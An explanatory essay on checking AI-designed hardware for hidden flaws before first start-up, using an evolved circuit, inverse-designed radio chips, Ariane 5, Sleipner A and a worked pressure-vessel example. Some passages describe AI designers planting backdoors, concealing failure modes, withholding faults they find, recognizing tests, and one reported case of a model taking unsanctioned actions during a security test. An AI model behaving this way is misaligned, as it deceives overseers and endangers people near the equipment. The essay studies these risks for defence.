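# Checking AI-designed physical systems for hidden flaws before first operation

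## What AI designs today, and why the first start-up is hard to check

Pre-operational checking is the search for hidden flaws in an engineered system before its first operation, the first time the complete system runs with its real energy, fuel or load. Hidden flaws are faults that the checks so far have not revealed. Chip makers, engine builders and boiler inspectors all do some version of this checking, which ends when somebody decides whether the system may start.

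The designer is whoever produced the design, and the checker is whoever judges it; either can be a person, a team or an AI. When both were people with similar training, a checker who found an odd bracket or line of code could ask what it was for and usually get an answer. AI systems now do a growing share of the designing, and the checker still has to judge their designs even though some have features that nobody can explain, including the people who ran the AI.

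### What AI has designed by late 2026

AI design is furthest along in chips. Tom's Hardware reports that Synopsys, which sells chip-design software, has passed 100 production tape-outs (finished chip designs sent to be manufactured) with its AI tool DSO.ai. That tool searches through design options with a lot of human guidance. Newer systems need less. Darth Sahara (2026), in *ИИ сам спроектировал чип для ИИ*, describes a system from the company Architect Labs that took an AI chip from specification to working prototype in two weeks. The system did the design, programming and verification without engineers. People still tend to choose the goal. In TechSpot's *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient* (2026), a startup's agents designed the processor, but people picked the 25 test programs it should be good at and let the agents tune on only ten of them. Live Science's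 *'Beyond human intuition'* reports that an AI algorithm has also shrunk three components of photonic chips, which carry signals as light, by up to 500 times. Shilov (2026), in *Silicon is starting to design silicon*, counts OpenAI's Jalapeño chip as part of the same trend.

Vehicles and engines take longer because their parts have to be made. AI has helped to design a flight test vehicle, Aires Tide. In the first half of 2026 it also helped undergraduates at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to design jet engines in the JARVIS Challenge, which MIT AeroAstro's *Can AI build a jet engine?* describes. The competition gave 31 students in seven teams four weeks to design, build and test a small engine of 50 to 100 pounds of thrust. They were to use AI as their main engineering partner, with practically no limit on use. Staff supervised safety and gave little design help.

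One team withdrew in the first week, and two eventually ran a full engine. The team Fast and Fractured had used AI heavily to compare architectures, and none of its members had worked on gas turbines. Its small combustor, the chamber where fuel burns, lit on the first attempt, but its complete engine then seized during the test when the rotor rubbed against the housing. The winners, 811 Crew, knew more about turbomachinery and had resisted using AI. Their engine started, switched to jet fuel and produced net thrust.

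Two engines are too few to support a broad conclusion. The teams differed in experience as well as in their use of AI, suppliers delayed Fast and Fractured for weeks, and MIT AeroAstro gives no cause for the seizure. A rotor can rub because of a design error or because of sloppy machining or assembly. The testing is more informative, because the combustor had worked well by itself and the fault appeared only when the whole engine ran.

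### Two designs that worked and that nobody could explain

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes an early case from the University of Sussex in 1996. Adrian Thompson used a genetic algorithm, a program that breeds designs by random variation and selection, to produce a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. The circuit had to fit in 100 cells of a field-programmable gate array, a chip with logic cells that software can reconfigure, and it had no clock or outside components. Many people thought the task impossible because each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, while the tones repeat every 1 millisecond and every 0.1 milliseconds.

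A string of 1,800 bits fixed what every cell did and how it connected to its neighbours. The computer loaded each of 50 such strings onto the real chip, played ten half-second tones and scored the circuit. It kept the best string unchanged and bred 49 new ones from the better scorers, with a few random mutations in each. It repeated this for 5,000 generations. The score depended only on the average output voltages during the low tone (V₁) and the high tone (V₁₀) and, apart from calibration constants, was proportional to |V₁ − V₁₀|.

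No circuit in the first generation could do the task, but by about generation 4,100 the best one did it without visible error. Thompson found that only 32 cells contributed. Several of those had no connected path to the output, yet holding one of them at a constant value badly degraded the circuit. Thompson suspected some local physical interaction, perhaps through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

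So the circuit depended on the physics of the silicon under it, which no wiring diagram shows. It worked over the 10 °C range in which it had evolved and began to make errors outside it (Thompson warmed the chip with a light bulb and cooled it by opening the laboratory windows on a chilly evening). Its score fell by about 7% in a different corner of the same chip, and it also did worse on a second chip of the same type. In later laboratory work, researchers could not reproduce its behaviour in simulation or with separate components. They ruled out most explanations but did not find the effect by which the circuit measures time. A checker can sometimes settle the question that matters for safety without fully understanding the design. Here, the researchers established that every high half of the input wave resets the whole circuit to a fixed state, which makes slow, long-term misbehaviour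 very unlikely.

The second case is a set of wireless chips that Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton University presented in 2024. Such chips send and receive the radio signals in phones and car radars, and engineers have long designed them by hand from a library of familiar shapes. The Princeton group used inverse design, in which an engineer specifies the behaviour wanted and a computer searches for a metal pattern that produces it, however strange. Boing Boing's *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones*, drawing on a later article by Sengupta, says that the prototypes beat the best silicon circuits on bandwidth, power and efficiency. "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better," Sengupta said in an account published by SciTechDaily. The AI also produced some faulty elements, which people had to correct.

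The two cases are hard to understand for different reasons. Thompson's program worked directly on the chip, without a model of it, and the result exploited whatever that particular chip happened to do. An inverse-design program for radio chips usually judges its candidates in simulation, so it relies on physics that engineers have already written down. But the engineers have no explanation of the shape that would let them predict where the pattern stops working without running the simulator again.

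Princeton's group has since extended its radio-chip method towards whole circuits in *End-to-end RFIC Topology Synthesis and Design combining Reinforcement learning and Inverse Design* (2025). Princeton University's *Princeton will lead U.S. effort to design better chips for wireless communication* (2025) announced a $10 million government-industry effort led by Sengupta. At the University of Southern California, Vinay Chenna and Hossein Hashemi have gone from one layer of patterned metal to as many as seven. *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (Gruet, 2026) describes how their program divides the layers into tiny pixels, adds or removes metal at one of them, simulates the circuit, and keeps the change only if performance improves. A single component has about 10³²⁴ possible layouts. A commercial factory has made the chips, and they perform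 very well, but neither Chenna nor Hashemi, who has designed such circuits for nearly 30 years, can say why the geometries work.

Their program is a guided random search. It contains no neural network and learned nothing from examples. Even a perfect way to read an AI's reasoning would therefore not always give the checker an explanation, because some designs involve no reasoning, only a very long series of trials.

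### Verification, validation and three kinds of hidden flaw

Engineers divide checking into two parts, verification and validation. Verification means showing that a system meets its specification, the written statement of what the system must do and must never do. Validation means showing that the specification fits the real need, or that a model of the system fits the real world.

Thompson's circuit shows the difference. Its specification was in effect the score, and its score was almost perfect. But someone selling tone detectors would need them to work in winter and on every chip of that type, and the score covered neither requirement. It also did not specify which tone should give the high voltage. Partway through the run, the best circuits swapped the two tones without lowering their scores, because the formula took an absolute value. Thompson proposed adding the missing conditions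 to the specification by testing every candidate on about ten chips from separate batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. Thompson did not promise that this would succeed, since nobody can test every combination of conditions.

Checking the radio chips means validating the simulator. It predicts that each pattern will work well, and measurements on manufactured chips show that the predictions were right, at least for those chips under those conditions.

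Hidden flaws come in three kinds, and *Risks of AI-driven product development and strategies for their mitigation* (Göpfert, Weinand and colleagues, 2025) discusses a version of each.

A mistake is a failure of the design to meet a correct specification. Göpfert and colleagues expect AI designers to make many mistakes at first and fewer later, and they point out that people look less carefully as mistakes become rare. Automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine produces, makes this worse. In a hypothetical case, a designer makes 100 mistakes and reviewers catch 90, so ten get through. If a better designer makes only ten, but reviewers have become inattentive and trusting and catch only one, nine get through, almost as many as before. Göpfert and colleagues give no measurements from hardware to support their prediction, but they do cite studies in which software developers were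 overconfident about the security of code they had written with AI tools.

A missing requirement is something important that the specification leaves out, often because it was so obvious to people that nobody wrote it down. The design still meets the specification as written. Göpfert and colleagues treat this as a form of misalignment, a mismatch between the objective as the AI interprets it and what people intended. Even thorough verification cannot find a missing requirement, because it compares the design with the same incomplete specification.

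A planted flaw is a fault that a person or an AI put into the design on purpose. Göpfert and colleagues mention that outsiders could manipulate an AI designer into creating a backdoor, and that the AI system could itself be the source of harm, for instance by concealing how its product can fail. A planted flaw usually violates the specification, so verification can in principle catch it, but whoever planted it may know which tests the checker will run. Running more ordinary tests therefore may not improve the odds of finding a planted flaw, as it does for a mistake.

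### Why trial and error stops working

Most engineering knowledge came from things that broke, and trial and error still works very well when a failure does little damage. Thompson's experiment was close to ideal for it. It tested 50 candidates over 5,000 generations, or about 250,000 trials, which took roughly two weeks at five seconds each. Nearly all of the early circuits were useless, but they did no harm because no configuration could damage the chip. The Californian program likewise tries thousands of patterns in simulation before anyone pays to have one made in metal.

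If a failed trial destroys the system, the designer loses the hardware and probably much of the evidence about what went wrong, and the next trial may be months away. If the failure can also harm people nearby, the trial is an experiment on them, and the lessons for the next version do not make up for that. The JARVIS engine tests were an intermediate case. A seized rotor ended one team's test, but the engine was small and staff were there to keep people safe. A full-size turbine or a chemical plant leaves much less margin for failure.

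A successful first trial is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. A system that fails catastrophically on one start in 1,000, at random, will almost certainly start safely the first time. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, an operator would need about 3,000 starts in a row without a failure, since 0.999^3,000 is about 0.05. No one tests a power station that many times. The calculation also assumes that failures occur at random, which is a poor assumption for a missing requirement that matters only in a hard frost, and a worse one for a planted flaw.

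So most of the evidence has to be gathered before the system is first started. How hard it is to get that evidence depends partly on whether checking a design is easier than producing it, and researchers disagree about that.

### An example: the heated pressure vessel

An invented example helps keep the checks concrete. An electric heater turns some of the water in a closed steel vessel into steam. The pressure must stay below 12 bar, about twelve times atmospheric pressure. The vessel's calculated failure pressure is 20 bar. A controller reads a pressure sensor and sets the heater. An AI designed both the controller's code and the chip that runs it.

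The margin is the distance between the worst expected operating condition and the condition at which the system fails. Here it is 8 bar, but about 24 °C of overheating would use it up, because steam pressure climbs steeply with temperature. Water boils at around 190 °C under 12 bar and a little above 210 °C under 20 bar. The 20 bar failure pressure is also only a calculated figure, which nobody has confirmed by bursting the vessel.

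Even a machine this simple can have all three kinds of flaw. The first is a mistake. The controller might average its pressure readings over too long a period and cut the heater too late when the pressure rises fast. The second is a missing requirement. The specification might require only that the controller keep the sensor reading below 12 bar, and not mention a sensor that sticks at 9 bar. The controller could then keep heating as the real pressure passed 20 bar and still meet its specification. The third is a deliberate flaw. Someone might design the controller to hold the pressure perfectly in every ordinary test but leave the heater on in one rare situation.

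The person who must approve the first start can do the checks that need only documents and computers before those that need heat and pressure. The first step is to decide which flaws to look for, since that determines what counts as evidence. Someone independent of the designer then checks the design. The control code comes next, and it may be possible to produce a formal proof, which is a machine-checked mathematical demonstration that a model of the system has a stated property. The next steps are to check the chip's design and to search the chips themselves for hidden functions. The work then moves to hardware, with tests of the parts and a measurement of the real margin. After that comes a guard, a simple and separately checked device that can cut the heater whatever the controller does. The start-up goes in stages, and people accept the results of each stage before the next begins. The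 decision to run the vessel at its full working pressure comes last.

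## Deciding which flaws to look for

The person who will approve the pressure vessel's first start needs a written list of what the vessel must never do. Later checks depend on this list, because a formal proof establishes only the property that somebody thought to state, and a pressure test cannot rule out dangers unrelated to pressure. Engineers call the process of making the list hazard analysis. One common method works forward from the parts to possible accidents, and a newer one works back from the accidents.

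### From broken parts to accidents

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) goes back to a US military procedure of 1949. For each part of the design, an analyst writes down how it could fail, how that would affect the rest of the system, and whether anyone would notice in time. In a common industrial version, the analyst also scores each failure's severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiplies the three scores.

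Suppose the vessel's pressure sensor sticks at 9 bar. The analyst might give this a 10 for severity because the vessel could burst, a 3 for likelihood, and a 9 for difficulty of detection because the reading looks normal. Multiplying the scores gives 270. A burnt-out heating element might score 2, 5 and 1, which gives 10, so the sensor gets attention first. But multiplying can mislead, because a deadly failure that is rare and fairly easy to spot (10 × 2 × 2 = 40) ranks below a nuisance that scores 4 on everything (64). In 2019, the car industry's joint American and German handbook replaced the multiplication with a table that gives severity the most weight.

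FMEA suits things that break. It helps much less with the controller that averages its pressure readings over too long a period, because every part of that controller does what its designer intended. An analyst can add a line such as "software gives the wrong output", but that line doesn't specify when the output would be wrong.

### From accidents back to their causes

Nancy Leveson of MIT developed systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) for accidents that happen with every part in working order, because something gave a command that was unsafe in the circumstances or did not give one that was needed. She and John Thomas published a handbook for it in 2018. The analysis has four steps.

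The analyst begins by naming the losses to avoid and the hazards, or states of the system, that could lead to them. For the vessel, the losses are injury to people nearby and destruction of the vessel. The hazards include actual pressure above 12 bar, a heater running with no water around it, and someone opening the vessel while it is still under pressure. The specification in the example covered only the sensor's pressure reading, so the analyst has corrected one requirement and added two before looking at the design.

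The next step is to draw what controls what. An operator sets the target pressure, the controller switches the heater on and off, and the sensor sends the pressure reading back to the controller. Even this small drawing shows a weakness in the design, because the controller gets all its information about the vessel from a single sensor.

In the third step the analyst takes every command in the drawing and considers four ways in which it could be unsafe.

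| How a command can be unsafe | Example from the vessel |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | The controller does not switch the heater off as the real pressure reaches 12 bar |
| Something gives it when it is dangerous | The controller switches the heater on when the water is too low |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The controller switches the heater off only after the pressure has passed 12 bar |
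| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The controller keeps the heater on for a fixed warm-up time, although the vessel was already hot |

Last, the analyst looks for causes of each entry. If the heater stays on at 12 bar, the sensor may have stuck, or the operator may have typed the target pressure in the wrong units. The controller may also have sent the right command to a heater switch whose contacts had welded together. Most of these causes lead to a checkable requirement. For example, a thermometer in the water would reveal a stuck sensor. Water boils at about 175 °C under 9 bar, so a temperature of 190 °C would mean that the real pressure had already reached about 12 bar. The specification can require the controller to cut the heater whenever the temperature and pressure readings don't match. But no change to the controller can open welded contacts, which is one reason for having a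 separate guard.

This method also covers planted flaws. A hidden function that leaves the heater on in some rare situation belongs in the same row of the table as a programming mistake with the same effect, so the analyst does not have to guess who might plant it or how.

STPA's weak point is its first step, in which people list the losses and hazards they can think of. Nothing in the method shows that the list is complete. An AI can draft a longer list in minutes, but if it also designed the controller, its list may omit whatever the design overlooked. Reviewers can share blind spots in the same way.

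### Code that met another rocket's requirement

The European launcher Ariane 5 first flew on 4 June 1996. About 40 seconds after the flight sequence began, it veered off its path, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to software running a function that Ariane 5 did not need.

The rocket measured its position and movement with an inertial reference system, a unit of gyroscopes and accelerometers with its own computer. The rocket carried two, with identical hardware and software, so that the main computer could switch to the spare if the active one failed. Before lift-off, each unit ran an alignment routine to work out which way was down and which was north. The routine's results were meaningless once the rocket was moving, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight.

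It did so because of a requirement for earlier Ariane rockets. If the countdown stopped in its last few seconds, the launch crew wanted to restart it without repeating an alignment that took 45 minutes or more. So the engineers let the routine run for 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode, long enough for the ground equipment to take back control. Crews used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 was prepared for launch differently and didn't need the feature, but the project kept it so that the software would stay the same as on the earlier rockets.

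Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4. The alignment routine had to convert a number that depended on that speed from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit integer, with a maximum of 32,767. The number was too big, so the conversion produced an error. The specification required the unit to report any such error, store the details and shut down its processor. The spare unit shut down first, and the active one shut down a fraction of a second later for the same reason. The main computer then read the active unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the nozzles hard over to correct a deviation that had not happened.

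No component had broken. The Inquiry Board found that people in the Ariane programme had planned only for random hardware failures, for which an identical spare is a sensible safeguard. An FMEA built on that assumption could easily have recorded that if the unit failed, the spare would take over and the flight would continue. But an identical spare is useless when both units contain the same design error. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which one cause defeats several supposedly independent checks or safeguards.

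Analysts had identified seven variables whose conversion could cause this kind of error, and had protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected, partly to keep the computer's workload below 80%, and reasoned that physical limits or a large margin would keep the values in range. They were wrong about the variable that caused the failure, and the Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so nobody tested the unit against an Ariane 5 flight, although a ground test with simulated signals would have exposed the fault. Simulations of the complete flight might also have caught it, but in 1992 the project decided to run them with software models instead of the real units.

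The Board blamed errors in the specification and the design, and said the review process contributed to the failure. It acknowledged that reviews in a programme this size catch thousands of problems and that this type of error is hard to see. It recommended that reviewers identify every implicit assumption the code makes about the values it will receive, and judge the substance of each argument instead of confirming that somebody had done a check.

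STPA might have helped, because an analyst who listed "the guidance unit stops sending direction data in flight" as unsafe would have had reason to question the shutdown rule, regardless of what might trigger a shutdown. But that line is easy to write in hindsight, and an analyst in 1992 might not have written it.

### The fusion generator and the question nobody asked

The Ariane engineers could have found the answer if they had asked the right question. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, describes a similar problem with an AI designer in *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*. Someone asks GPT-N, an imagined successor to the language model GPT-3, to design a cheap, simple fusion generator that could power a house. The generator works, the user puts the plans online, and soon everyone has cheap, clean power. But the user never asked whether the design could easily be turned into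 a bomb. It could, and asking GPT-N would have revealed this. By the time other people find out, the plans have spread too widely to withdraw.

The AI in this story correctly answers an incomplete question and hides nothing. Wentworth concludes that a system is unsafe if its safety depends on the user asking the right question, because people most need a powerful AI for problems that are too complicated for them, and they are least likely to foresee the dangers of those problems. Wentworth would rather have the designer deal with the danger once, as the makers of some table saws have done with a brake that stops the blade when it touches skin.

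One reader of the essay objected that accident rates have probably been falling for centuries as people learned how accidents happen, and expected the same with AI. That is plausible when someone survives to study the accident, but much less so when the first accident cannot be undone. Another reader called the scenario misuse rather than misalignment, and wanted to control who can get such designs. This distinction matters for policy, but a checker has to think of the bomb either way. A third suggested that the AI should discuss the consequences with the user before handing anything over. That would help if the AI is honest and knows the danger, but it would not help with a planted flaw, because the checker would be relying on the designer under suspicion. Someone also noted that a bomb-maker needs materials as well as a design.

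Another, more practical reply is that ordinary review would raise the question. Reviewers of any machine that holds a lot of energy ask how quickly it could all be released, and people who license nuclear equipment routinely think about weapons. A real fusion generator would have to satisfy both groups before anyone could sell it.

This is a good reply for familiar dangers, but reviewers' questions come largely from past accidents and abuses, so a review is weakest where the danger is new. Ariane 5 had reviews at every level, with outside experts, but the reviewers did not realise what the alignment routine could do in flight. The person in the garage also has no reviewers, and if AI makes it easier for individuals to turn an idea into a working machine, more machines will start up without a review.

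### Whether a weaker checker can judge a stronger designer

Wentworth's scenario is part of a longer disagreement with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth writes that Christiano thinks checking a solution is generally easier than finding one. If so, people can give hard problems to AI systems more capable than themselves, inspect the results and keep only the good work. Plenty of everyday experience suggests that checking is easier. Reviewing a paper takes less time than writing it, and an auditor can often uncover a fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it.

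Wentworth thinks Christiano is completely wrong about this. In his view, someone who researches any household object in depth, such as a refrigerator, will usually find that it is bad in some way the owner would gladly have paid to avoid. The owner didn't know what to look for when buying it and missed the flaw, so the manufacturer had no reason to fix it. More rigour does not solve this. If an AI supplied a mathematical proof that a certain refrigerator was the best one for a particular buyer, the buyer could not tell whether the proof made the right assumptions about what they wanted.

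One reader replied that a buyer does not need the best possible refrigerator, only one that improves life for a reasonable amount of effort, and that research into popular products mostly reveals clever features. Wentworth and Christiano have debated whether single-hose portable air conditioners are a bad product. Two careful people disagreed even though anyone can buy one and measure the room temperature, which supports at least part of Wentworth's argument.

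In computer science, the halting problem is an extreme example of checking being harder than producing. It is easy to write a program that halts, meaning that it finishes instead of running for ever, such as one that prints a single word. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it halts. The intuition that checking is easier comes from problems like sudoku, where anyone can check a finished grid in a minute. Those problems are a biased sample, because they are used as examples precisely when their solutions are easy to check.

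In the halting example, the checker does not have to accept every program. If the designer sends one that halts only if some unsolved mathematical conjecture is false, the checker can send it back and ask for one that obviously halts. Turing proved that no method can determine whether a program halts for all programs, but a checker who can send work back needs only a method that works on the acceptable ones.

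That reply covers designs that are visibly obscure, but not designs that only seem clear. A reader of *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* argued that a reviewer who is unsure can ask for an explanation, so the risky case is a reviewer who is sure but has overlooked something. The reader expected good reviewers to make this mistake only rarely. That may be true when designers are honest, although the Ariane reviewers were presumably good and still missed a flaw. A designer who is hiding something has an advantage, because they can put all their effort into concealing one spot while the reviewer has to check the whole design.

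The checker can partly make up for this disadvantage by using other AI systems to look for faults. It may take a very capable system to find a dangerous sequence of sensor readings, but once it has found one, the checker can run the sequence and watch what the controller does, without having to trust the system that found it. If the AI systems report nothing, however, the checker cannot tell whether the design has no faults, the systems missed one, or they found one and did not report it.

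### Which engineering tasks are easy to check

A single machine can contain some tasks that fit Christiano's view and others that fit Wentworth's. Checking is easy when the requirement is narrow and someone can measure the result. The performance of the Princeton radio chips is easy to check because an engineer can measure a finished chip's bandwidth on a bench within a working day. A steel bracket that has to carry a known load is also easy to check.

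Checking gets harder when the requirement is that something must never happen. The vessel's controller must never leave the heater on above 12 bar, whatever it has read and done before. If the chip stores just 100 bits, it has 2¹⁰⁰ possible internal states, or about 10³⁰. A tester who tried a billion of them every second would need about 40 trillion years. A formal proof can sometimes cover all the states at once, but someone first has to write the requirement in exact mathematical terms, which Wentworth expects to take at least as much work as writing the code.

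Flaws that take years to appear are harder to confirm. An AI might warn that a weld in the vessel will crack after 15 years of heating and cooling. The checker can't test this in an afternoon, as they could with the dangerous sequence of sensor readings. Accelerated tests and calculations help, but they rely on assumptions about how the metal ages.

The hardest thing to check is whether the requirements are the right ones, as with the generator that could become a bomb. More computing power or a better proof does not settle this, because the difficulty is in deciding what to ask. Wentworth seems to be right on this point, which is why hazard analysis has to come before the other checks and why people with different backgrounds should do it.

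Wentworth's example of a large project is less convincing, because whether a failure can be explained depends a lot on what the engineers arranged to record. In the example, a hundred people each make one part of an expensive product that gets only one try, and it fails. Wentworth says that even afterwards a worker could not tell whose part was at fault without a long and costly investigation. That can happen, as with the seized rotor in the MIT engine competition, for which no cause has been reported. But the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board began work on 13 June 1996 and signed its report explaining the launch failure on 19 July. It had recordings from the flight, recovered both guidance units, and could reproduce the failure by running the software again.

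Much depends on whether the checker can reject a controller for being too complicated. A checker who can do so can keep asking until a simpler one arrives, which makes the job more like checking the sudoku. The simpler controller may be slower or use more power, which matters little for a steam vessel but matters more for a product whose whole appeal is a design nobody would have thought of. If the launch date is fixed and only one design is available, the checker has to judge that design however complicated it is, and Wentworth's objections apply in full.

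### How seriously to take planted flaws

Mistakes and missing requirements turn up in every large project. It is harder to know how much effort a checker should put into looking for flaws that an AI might have planted. There is little direct evidence about planted flaws in machines and chips, and the closest evidence concerns whether AI models are likely to cause serious harm by pursuing their own aims.

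The August *Risk Report* (2026) from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argues that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models in high-stakes settings is low. The argument's first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which roughly means the ability to do harmful things unnoticed. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary, notes that the company rated the same risk "very low" in its previous report.

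METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low. Their main reason was that the models' capabilities were still limited, and they put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards or its success in training the models to behave well. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they were not sure that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk. The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto it but removed nothing.

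The reason for the rating matters more to a checker than the rating itself, because a model that is safe because it is well behaved might stay safe as it gets better at engineering, while one that is safe because it could not cause serious harm may not. The rating also covers models only up to July 2026. In November, METR again agreed, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. METR also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that automates research and development.

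The rating is also about catastrophes. Causing one would presumably take a model many steps, giving people many chances to notice. Planting one bad line in the code for a steam vessel would take far fewer. A low risk of catastrophe therefore doesn't imply a low risk of a planted flaw in this controller, and nobody has published a good estimate of the second risk. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods even for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. One limitation Anthropic lists is that its models may recognize tests more often than it believes.

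Models sometimes go beyond their instructions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs of a British government security test. The model was trying to complete its task. It had internet access, and some safeguards were turned off. These actions were very different from sabotaging a design, but they are a reason not to assume that an AI designer will stay within its instructions.

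On this evidence, the person approving the vessel should expect mistakes and missing requirements to be much more likely than a fault the AI planted for reasons of its own. People can plant faults too, and METR's judgement is no guide to that risk. It makes sense to spend most of the effort on ordinary flaws and to add checks against planted ones in proportion to the harm a failure could do. Some of those checks take little extra work. The hazard list already includes a heater that stays on above 12 bar, and a device that cuts the power at that pressure works the same way whether the cause is a stuck sensor or sabotage.

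## Getting an independent check of the design

Once the hazard list exists, somebody other than the designer has to check the vessel's design against it. This second check adds less the more it tends to miss the same flaws as the first. Engineers have repeatedly overestimated how different two checks were.

### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose two reviewers examine the same design and each misses 10% of its flaws. If their misses are independent, meaning the second reviewer is no more likely to miss a flaw that the first one missed, both miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the flaws. Out of 200 flaws, two get past both reviewers, compared with 20 for a single reviewer.

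Now suppose that 30% of each reviewer's misses have a shared cause, such as the same textbook or the same out-of-date drawing. This is a common-mode failure, like the conversion error that shut down both of Ariane 5's guidance units. Reliability engineers estimate its effect on duplicated equipment with the beta-factor formula, in which beta is the fraction of failures that have a shared cause. With a beta of 0.3, both reviewers miss 3% of the flaws for the shared reason, and each misses another 7% separately. The proportion that both miss is

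0.07² + 0.03 = 0.0349, or about 3.5%.

Seven of the 200 flaws now get through. A third reviewer with the same weakness would reduce that only to about six, or 3.03% (0.07³ + 0.03), because the shared cause makes every reviewer miss nearly all of the flaws that remain.

The 30% is an assumption, and a project rarely knows the true figure. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a related formula with a quantity that someone can measure by giving both reviewers the same set of known errors. If the reviewers miss proportions p₁ and p₂ and the correlation between their misses is ρ, both miss

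p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two reviewers each miss 10% of flaws and their misses have a correlation of 0.3, both will miss 3.7% of flaws. Replacing one with an equally skilled reviewer who thinks more differently, so that the correlation falls to 0.2, reduces this to 2.8%. Keeping the correlation at 0.3 and halving both miss rates reduces it to 1.7%. A reviewer's skill can therefore matter more than how different the reviewer is, so the most independent person available may not be the best choice if they know little about boilers.

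### What two checks can have in common

The vessel's failure pressure of 20 bar came from a computer simulation, and one way to check it is a hand calculation. For a thin-walled cylinder, the failure pressure is roughly the strength of the steel times the wall thickness, divided by the radius. If the steel gives way at 250 megapascals, the wall is 2 mm thick and the radius is 250 mm, the answer is 250 × 2 ÷ 250 = 2 megapascals, or 20 bar. This takes a minute, and it would catch the mistake if somebody had entered half the true radius and the simulation had given 40 bar. But it ignores the welds and the hole for the pressure sensor, which a simulation can handle much better.

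But both calculations take the strength of the steel from the supplier's certificate. If the delivered steel gives way at 180 megapascals, the vessel will fail at about 14 bar, and both calculations will still give 20. Two people using different methods will have made the same mistake because they started from the same number. To get independent data, someone has to test a piece of the delivered steel.

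So the person approving the vessel should ask what each check shares with the original work, including people, tools, data and assumptions about the physics. The usual options differ in what they share.

| Second check | What is new | What it may still share with the first |
|---|---|---|
| Hand calculation | The method, with few assumptions, all of them visible | Material data and standard strength formulas |
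| Second simulation program | The software, and sometimes the theory behind it | Drawings, loads and the way the analyst divided up the structure |
| Different AI model | The developer and some of the training | The specification, much of the training data and common misconceptions |

Hand calculation works best on shapes that engineers already understand. Nobody has a simple formula for the Princeton radio chips, so checking one of those designs before manufacture requires a second simulator.

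### Sleipner A

Sleipner A was a gas platform for the Norwegian part of the North Sea, with a deck designed to stand on a hollow concrete base 110 metres high. Before builders tow such a base out to sea, they sink it almost completely in a sheltered fjord and float the deck over the top. The base is then about 20 metres deeper than it will be in service, so the water pressure on it peaks before the platform produces any gas. On 23 August 1991, the Sleipner base was about five metres short of the planned depth when a wall broke. Water came in faster than the pumps could remove it, and the base sank and imploded. The total loss was about $700 million.

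The wall belonged to a tricell, a small triangular space between the base's large round cells. Tricells were open at the top and filled with water, so their walls had to resist the water's full pressure. The wall broke under about 65 metres of water. *Failure of an Offshore Platform* (Collins, Vecchio and colleagues, 2000) explains that it should have held safely under 70 metres and, with a safety factor of 1.5, should not have broken until 105 metres.

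Two errors had combined. First, the designers underestimated the shear force at the ends of the wall, which tends to make one part of the concrete slide past the next. They had used finite element analysis, in which a computer divides a structure into small pieces and calculates the forces in each. SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, put the underestimate at 47%. Second, the designers overestimated how much shear the wall could resist, partly because they used formulas from the Norwegian concrete code of 1977. A separate investigation by the builder reached the same main conclusion, and according to Draugen Industriminne's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018), full-scale tests of eight sections confirmed it.

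The design process included checks by hand. The software examined several thousand places on the structure under several hundred load combinations and selected the critical ones for engineers to check. Both errors made the ends of the tricell walls look safe, so the software did not select those places. The engineers were different people using a different method, but they still relied on the computer model to determine which places they checked. The project's expensive formal quality assurance did not catch the errors either.

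An engineer who had chosen that wall themselves could have estimated the shear quickly from little more than the water pressure and the wall's length, because a wall held at both ends passes about half of the water's force to each end. Collins and colleagues argue that engineers should always do such calculations, however complex the structure. But the calculation might not have saved Sleipner A. The standard formulas for the wall's strength predicted failure at 120 metres of water, comfortably above the required 105, so an engineer who got the shear right could still have approved the wall.

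An analysis based on different physics avoided that mistake. After the loss, the design firm hired Collins and Vecchio, whose group at the University of Toronto had spent 25 years testing reinforced concrete and building software from the results. Their first run predicted failure at 62 metres. They already knew where and at what depth the wall had broken, so this is less impressive than a prediction made beforehand. Still, their program relied on different experiments from the design formulas, which made it a better check than running a second commercial program on the same description of the wall.

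The Toronto analyses also showed that a small amount of extra steel would have prevented the accident. Steel ties ran through the lower part of the wall but stopped just below the place where it broke. Extending them upwards, or making one type of bar about half a metre longer, would have let the wall withstand roughly another 20 metres of water. That would have been enough for the operation in the fjord, but not enough to meet the full safety factor.

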